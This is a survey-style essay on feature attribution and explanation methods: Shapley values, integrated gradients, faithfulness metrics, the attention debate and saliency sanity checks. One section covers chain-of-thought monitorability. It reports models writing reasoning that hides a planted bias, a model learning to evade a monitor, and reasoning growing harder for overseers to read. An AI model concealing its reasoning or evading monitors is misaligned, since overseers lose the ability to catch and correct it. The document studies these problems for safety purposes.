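Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant has missed a payment ($x_1$) or has a low income ($x_2$), so its output is $x_1$ OR $x_2$. An applicant with both problems has the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). If $x_1$ is changed from 0 to 1 first, the output changes from 0 to 1, and changing $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ is changed first, the whole change in output is attributed to $x_2$ instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

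Integrated gradients needs a smooth function. One obvious candidate, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, won't do, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that its gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ also matches OR on all four inputs. Its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which equals $1 - \alpha$ along the line, so

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

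and $x_2$ gets the same. The scores add up to 1, and the two interchangeable features get equal credit.

Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so the bank still refuses the loan, although an applicant might reasonably conclude from these scores that fixing either problem would help. Now suppose that another bank refuses only applicants with both problems, so that its model is $x_1$ AND $x_2$. Both methods again give scores of 1/2 and 1/2 at (1, 1), but fixing either problem would now get the loan. The right advice is therefore opposite in the two cases even though the attributions are identical. This doesn't violate any axiom, because the axioms govern how to divide the total change in output, while the applicant was asking about the effect of one particular change.

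Kumar and colleagues give several more cases of this kind. If a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is a hundred times larger than another. Adding a redundant feature can also change the scores. If the first bank's model takes a third input that always copies $x_2$, the income input, and refuses the loan when any of the three is 1, its decisions are unchanged, but the Shapley scores become 1/3 each. The share for missed payments therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues also criticise the additivity axiom in Shapley's original theorem. Game theorists have described this axiom, the counterpart of linearity, as "mathematically convenient".

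A rival formal definition does distinguish the two banks. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) define a sufficient explanation as a set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the same prediction however the other features vary within a stated range. In the OR model either feature alone is sufficient, while in the AND model both are needed. The drawback is that finding the smallest such set in an ordinary network can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features, and each check is a hard computation. Their faster algorithm works only for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results.

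Two papers argue against Shapley values using a related definition, under which a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule-based explanation that can't be shortened. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions of any number of variables. These results refute Shapley values only if one accepts this definition of relevance, which is not part of the Shapley axioms.

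### An impossibility theorem

The banks could be an unlucky example. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which later appeared in the journal *PNAS*, proved that the problem is general. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or that it would lower it. The user may apply any rule at all to the attribution scores. The theorem states that

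$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the user's guaranteed rates of being right when the first and the second hypothesis is true. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin does equally well.

The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, under two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the range that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not cover the OR example, because each feature there has only two values, although the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

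A one-feature case shows why the theorem holds. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But at the input, the first function is increasing and the second is decreasing. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such a pair for any score and any two local behaviours.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, and training might never produce the worst ones. So the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing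 on images. For anyone deciding whether to use these tools, the experiments matter more than the theorem because they involve trained networks.

The proposed remedy is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten watermark pixels affect that output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This is slow, but it answers the user's question.

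*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable across equally accurate models, and complete (ordering every pair). Equally accurate models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the next. The core argument takes four lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

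### Credit for an unrelated feature

In all these examples the question is about the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that users often want to know about the world as well. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, which improves predictions although it is unrelated to the target.

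*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this with simple arithmetic. The target $z$ is 1 for ill and −1 for healthy. The first feature is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a disturbance, and the second is $x_2 = \eta$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. For an ill patient with $\eta = 3$, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 4 and −3, so a feature that carries no information about the illness gets a score almost as large in magnitude as the one that does.

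The axioms force this answer. Linearity splits the model into $x_1$ and $-x_2$, dummy assigns the credit for each part to its own feature, and completeness fixes the amounts. So no method that satisfies these axioms can also have what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, under which only features associated with the target get credit. They list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients among the methods that lack it. People can make the same mistake with simple linear models, by assuming that a feature with a nonzero weight is associated with the target.

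The model does subtract $x_2$, and setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 4, so −3 seems right as an account of the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but they object to the conclusions people draw from the scores. A hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be exploiting that information or removing its influence from another feature, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. How often this matters is unclear, since *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate.

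The property has somewhat influenced the design of methods, mostly within the same group. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed Pattern, which scores a feature by how closely it varies with the model's output and gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. Newer versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend it to non-linear models and satisfy the property under stated conditions. Because Pattern came before the definition, it is hard to say how much the definition contributed.

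### Why the methods disagree

Meanwhile, people who used several attribution methods had noticed that the results conflicted. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but hardly at all about the exact scores. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6.

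They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a mathematical account of the conflict. They show that eight popular methods all solve the same problem, which is to find the simple model $g$ that best matches the complex model $f$ near an input $x_0$:

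$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The methods differ in how they measure the mismatch $\ell$ and in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, the altered inputs on which they compare the two models. Plain gradients use tiny changes around the input. Integrated gradients uses points on the line from the baseline, and SHAP and LIME switch features on and off in combination, with different weights. In the smooth OR example, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both features because the function is flat there, while SHAP gives each feature 1/2 because it accounts for the whole change from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

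Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation, so no method is best in general. They suggest choosing methods that exactly recover the model when it is that simple. This is a useful check, but a loan applicant can't use it to decide which neighbourhood matters.

This explains why the methods disagree, but it doesn't show that any of them is worse than the others. Someone who wants to know what happens if one feature changes still has to work out which neighbourhood matches that question. Making the methods agree wouldn't solve the user's problem either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them, but integrated gradients and SHAP already agree on the OR example, and both mislead the applicant.

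### Whether anyone changed course

There is little evidence that these results have reduced the use of attributions. Most respondents to the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues still used them, although a single survey can't show whether use had fallen. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the uniqueness theorem's claim that only Shapley values have the three properties. Some researchers have become more careful about what the theorem covers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist.

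Defenders can fairly say that the negative results depend on complicated models. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common attributions tell a user nothing about an arbitrary model beyond its prediction, but are informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. This defence is reasonable for a small model of loan data but much weaker for an image classifier, where the methods also did badly in experiments on real networks.

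Another defence is that people find attributions useful. About three-quarters of the respondents to the 2026 survey said that explanation methods had helped at least moderately in a recent project, often with understanding data or debugging. An attribution can be useful for deciding where to look even if it can't answer a precise question. But the survey answers are weak evidence that the scores mean what users think they mean. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

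## Faithfulness scores and the disputes they were meant to settle

An explanation can convince people, and even help them, without matching what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers who explained language-processing models kept confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

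Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since they would trust the model when it highlighted words and doubt it when it highlighted punctuation, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

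Researchers therefore tend to test faithfulness automatically, and each test depends on an assumption about what reasoning is. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is unfaithful if its explanation changes when the input and output barely do.
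- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Under this assumption a heat map can be faithful, and deleting the top-scoring words should change the output.

None of these assumptions holds in general. A program that multiplies by repeated addition gives the same answers as one that looks them up in a table, so the model assumption is false if "reasoning" means the steps of the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already adopted a version of this assumption as an axiom, implementation invariance. The bank that refuses anyone with a missed payment or a low income breaks the linearity assumption, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg listed the assumptions without endorsing them. A method may fail a test based on one of them because the assumption is false.

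Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) thought that researchers were setting the bar for faithfulness too high. An explanation simplifies the model, so it has to be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always look for one and call the method unfaithful. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular group of inputs. They left it to others to define those degrees formally.

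### Scores based on deleting words

If a heat map marks the words that a model relied on, deleting those words should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores, which they released with seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

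Here $x$ is the whole text, $r$ is the highlighted part, $x \setminus r$ is the text without it, and $m$ is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a film review is positive, and an explanation highlights "superb" and "moving". Without those words, the probability falls to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. With only those words, the probability is 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Some methods score every word instead of highlighting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues apply the formulas to the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

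The same explanation can get the best possible result on one score and the worst on the other. In the example of the two banks from the discussion of Shapley values, an explanation for an applicant with both problems might highlight only the missed payment. At the bank that refuses people for either problem, the missed payment is enough for a refusal, so sufficiency is 0 (good), but removing it changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is also 0 (bad). At the bank that refuses only people with both problems, removing the missed payment reverses the decision, so comprehensiveness is 1 (good), but it isn't enough for a refusal by itself, so sufficiency is also 1 (bad). This is some progress, since Shapley values and integrated gradients were the same for both banks. But anyone who wants a single ranking of methods has to decide which score matters more.

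That decision affects real comparisons. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by gradients, by LIME, and by attention, a set of weights that the model computes. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but lost on sufficiency in five, by 0.015 at most. LIME beat attention on both measures in every dataset. So the two measures agreed when the gap between methods was large and often disagreed when it was small. LIME may have had an advantage because, like both measures, it works by altering the text and recording how the output changes.

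The same results show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On a dataset of medical trial reports, attention agreed with human-marked evidence far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement). But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for a random ordering of the words. The model did poorly on this task, perhaps because it attended to the right words without making much use of them.

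DeYoung and colleagues described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question. Even so, 56% of the papers in the literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues claimed to evaluate it, and researchers now have faithfulness scores for circuits too.

### Removing and retraining

When most of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, a model may fail on it because it saw nothing like it in training, and not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the average colour. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while a new model trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the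 pictures, and the original model had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

Their test, remove-and-retrain, uses this comparison to grade attribution methods. A method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train models from scratch on the altered images, and record the accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The two controls, a random ranking and a filter that picks out edges, don't use the model.

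Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp all did worse than the random ranking on three image datasets, and no better than the edge filter. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from fifteen noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two similar methods, one that squares the maps before averaging them and the other that takes their variance, did far better than random, and Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on this test, although the method satisfies its axioms.

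Retraining creates its own problem, because the new model isn't the one researchers wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the test with artificial data. They built sixteen features, four of which carry information about the label, and added shared random noise to all of them. They then removed features in the worst order they could devise, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features. They considered the result with retraining the correct assessment of such a bad ranking.

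But the twelve features are suppressors, like age in the blood pressure example. A model can use them to cancel the disturbance in the other four, and if it does, its accuracy should fall when they are removed. So the ranking that Hooker and colleagues call the worst possible may be partly right about the original model. Remove-and-retrain measures which features hold information about the label that a new model can't recover from the rest. That is useful to know about a dataset, but those features can differ from the ones the original model uses.

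*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so if it improves the score, the score must partly measure something else. The same paper lists eleven other papers that had used the test to compare attribution methods. Remove-and-retrain has therefore influenced how researchers evaluate methods, but its results are weaker evidence against the popular methods than they first seemed.

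### The argument over attention

By 2019 attention was a standard part of language-processing models. Such a model turns each word $t$ into a list of numbers $h_t$, gives it a weight $\alpha_t$, and bases its prediction on the weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr).$$

The weights add up to 1, $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map and treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

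Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for using attention weights as explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. To test the second requirement, they shuffled the weights at random, and then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction.

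Their explanation is that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's numbers. Suppose that after this mixing, one word would contribute 2.0 to the total if it had all the weight, and another would contribute 2.1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2.01, and swapping them gives 2.09, so the heat map reverses but the prediction hardly changes. Exceptions included a model that detected diabetes in hospital records, usually from a few telltale words. Changing its attention did change its prediction.

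Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component trained with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and picked new weights separately for each text. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation has to be the only one, writing that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

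Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest gave every word equal weight. This barely reduced the model's score on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so the model hardly needed attention there, and those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied a lot for some records in the diabetes data, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights there less striking.

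In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes data, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original weights were evidently higher on words that matter for the task. Finally, they trained a complete rival model that gave the same predictions with different attention, although its weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. The simple model usually scored much lower with weights from such rivals than with the original weights (0.503 on the diabetes data).

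Both sides agree on most of the facts. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the trained model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction might have several good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention can yield the same predictions, and cautioned anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation". The two sides disagree about whether an explanation must be unique, which no experiment can settle. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compared explanations of similar decisions by one model, in line with the prediction assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption and compared whole models. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

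No shared definition settled the argument. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) applied another standard, whether attention helps people understand a model, and concluded from human experiments that it doesn't. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) was still reviewing both sides, along with work arguing that the answer depends on the task.

Some researchers responded to Jain and Wallace's critique by designing new kinds of attention, including sparse versions that put weight on only a few words, according to *Order in the Court* (2021). The paper also reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention to give faithful explanations when saliency methods already existed for that purpose. Researchers still use attention weights, but sometimes claim less for them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid,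 describes them as a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

### From faithful reasoning to monitorable reasoning

A similar argument began when language models started writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether that account is accurate in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted biases in prompts, such as by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models often followed the bias to a wrong answer, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 points, and wrote reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the bias.

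The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead edited the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut it short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with filler. If researchers change a model's "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 3 = 9", the model should carry the error into its answer if it relies on its reasoning. This resembles comprehensiveness, applied to the model's own text instead of its input. The models' reliance on their reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

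In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank objected to calling tests like these measures of faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other and never examine its inner workings. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, and a model could pass them even if its text didn't describe how it computes anything. Their own measure, which they also present as a measure of self-consistency, compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation. The objection seems right about the limits of these tests. Inserting a mistake into the written text can show that an answer depends on the text, but not that the text includes everything else the answer depends on.

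Since 2025 much of the work on written reasoning has focused on a more practical question, which is whether developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed this kind of oversight and called it promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. Its stated motive is safety, so there is no reason to credit the change of question to Parcalabescu and Frank's critique.

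OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, adopts an earlier definition of monitorability: how well an observer can pick out specific facts about what a model does, for example whether it will cause harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it more narrowly: an AI agent is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* turns the idea into a score,

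$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of bad behaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

In the tests that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes, a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and predicts something about its behaviour. The monitor may have to detect whether a planted hint influenced the model, name the theorems the model applied, or predict whether the model will falsely claim to have finished a task. This is close to forward simulation, where an explanation that gave away the output inflated the score. Here, however, the monitor needs reasoning that gives away the model's plans.

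Reasoning can therefore be monitorable without being a complete account of the computation. If a model writes that it will copy the hinted answer, the monitor has enough evidence even if the text omits nearly everything else. An honest account can also be unmonitorable if the monitor is too weak to interpret it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail, and lists a weak monitor as one possible cause. A score depends on the model, the monitor and the set of behaviours, so two groups need the same tests to compare results. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets, along with code for the score. *The First Few Tokens Matter* applies six of the tests to twelve models.

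The latest results, which OpenAI reported in November 2026, are discouraging. They cover two indirect signs of monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase control over the reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

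OpenAI acknowledges that both signs are imperfect, and the one based on control looks particularly uncertain. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that further training and longer thinking made them worse at it, which it called good news. Across the twelve models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control and the monitoring test. A model that can hide its reasoning also won't necessarily do so.

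Still, evidence from testing before release points the same way. Taylor and colleagues found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The institute's summary of the results, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows.

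Monitorability has also given people something more concrete to argue about. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Both sides can measure how much a model can do without writing anything down, but they can't measure whether an explanation must be unique. Those measurements don't settle how much hidden reasoning is acceptable.

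The clearest case here of a formal idea guiding a method is the training stage described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026). It rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, or how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to obey or refuse a request, reasoning that always reveals which it will do carries one bit of information, and reasoning that reads the same either way carries none. The reward needs no monitor, which is an advantage because training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to hide things. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such pressure among the ways to lose monitorability.

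Bakker and Anwar's team tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method's objective depends directly on a formal quantity, which is strong evidence that formal definitions influenced its design. But reasoning that only states the output would also get a high reward, so the method may reveal more about what a model is about to do than about why.

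## Randomisation tests: does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

Deleting words or planting mistakes changes what a model reads. Adebayo and colleagues changed the model itself, and required a heat map to change when random weights replace the learned ones. Let $E(x; M)$ be the heat map that a method draws for image $x$ and trained model $M$, and let $M'$ be a network with the same architecture but random weights. The condition is

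$$E(x; M) \not\approx E(x; M').$$

A randomisation test can rule out a method even if nobody agrees on what an explanation is, because under any definition, an explanation of what a model learned has to depend on what the model learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines sharp transitions in a picture. Its outlines often fall on the object that a classifier has named, so they can pass for an explanation even though the edge detector never uses the classifier.

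The same reasoning applies to other requirements. Every method gives the same output after certain changes to the model or the data, and a user can reject a method for any task where one of those changes matters. For example, someone debugging a classifier needs a map that depends on the weights, although someone studying what an architecture does before training might not.

### The 2018 experiments

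Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights were left, and redrew the map after each layer. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

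The label randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on the result. This network can memorise its training set, and the test required it to reach over 95% accuracy there, but it can only guess on new images. If a method produces similar maps for both networks, it can't be explaining how images relate to labels. For example, if the map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor can't learn anything about the diagnosis from it.

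The researchers compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including the rank correlation between pixel scores, calculated with and without their signs. Including the signs can change the result. For example, if four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −4, 3, −2 and 1 afterwards, the rank correlation is 1 without signs and −1 with them.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp failed. It computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero on the way back through the network, and its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. On a network trained with shuffled labels, it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together, also failed. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces failures of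 this kind to the modified backward pass, and notes that methods using true gradients don't have this problem.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers was enough to scramble the signs and reduce the signed correlation to about zero, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. This is because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's own value. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and in an image of a digit on a black background, only the strokes can get a nonzero score. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

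### Tasks, noise and the order of the layers

The test assumes that the correct map for a trained network differs from the correct map for a random one. This may not be true for handwritten digits, because the digit is the only thing in the picture and even random layers respond to it, so both maps could correctly highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore uses tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, the researchers put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one whose class belonged to a chosen group. Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

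Guided BackProp depends on the weights in some cases, but this is not much help to someone with an ordinary classifier. If an untrained network would give the same map of a bird, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it highlights the right pixels.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure and to the order of randomisation. One of the 2018 measures, structural similarity, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

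$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, identical patches give 1 and patches of unrelated noise give about 0.005. A method that draws pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may account for part of their success.

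The objection to the order of cascading randomisation is that it starts at the output and leaves the lower layers intact until late. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron. These arguments explain why a good map might change only a little in the early stages. They are weaker once every layer is random, and Guided BackProp's maps didn't change then either.

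Binder and colleagues also found that Guided BackProp does well on a different test. They blurred the 30 patches that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 photographs. Blurring Guided BackProp's patches lowered the model's prediction more than blurring those from plain or integrated gradients. However, they didn't include an edge detector as a control, and one might also have found the object. In the retraining experiments by Hooker and colleagues, Guided BackProp did no better than an edge filter.

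Neither group of critics rejects the basic condition. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two corrected versions of the test, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures.

### What happened to Guided BackProp

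Adebayo and colleagues said they hoped to improve evaluation and were not giving a verdict on existing methods, but others treated the result as one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls any method that fails the check "unusable" and describes Guided BackProp as essentially an edge detector. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, says that methods that fail cannot effectively help users understand a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses Guided BackProp as its example of a method that fails a sanity check.

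This is good evidence that the method's reputation was damaged, but none of these works counts how many people use it. Some researchers still defend the family of methods it belongs to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. It accepts that their maps can look nearly identical after randomisation, but argues that the maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. The defenders have kept the methods but changed their account of what the maps mean, so the dispute is partly settled, more so than the one over attention.

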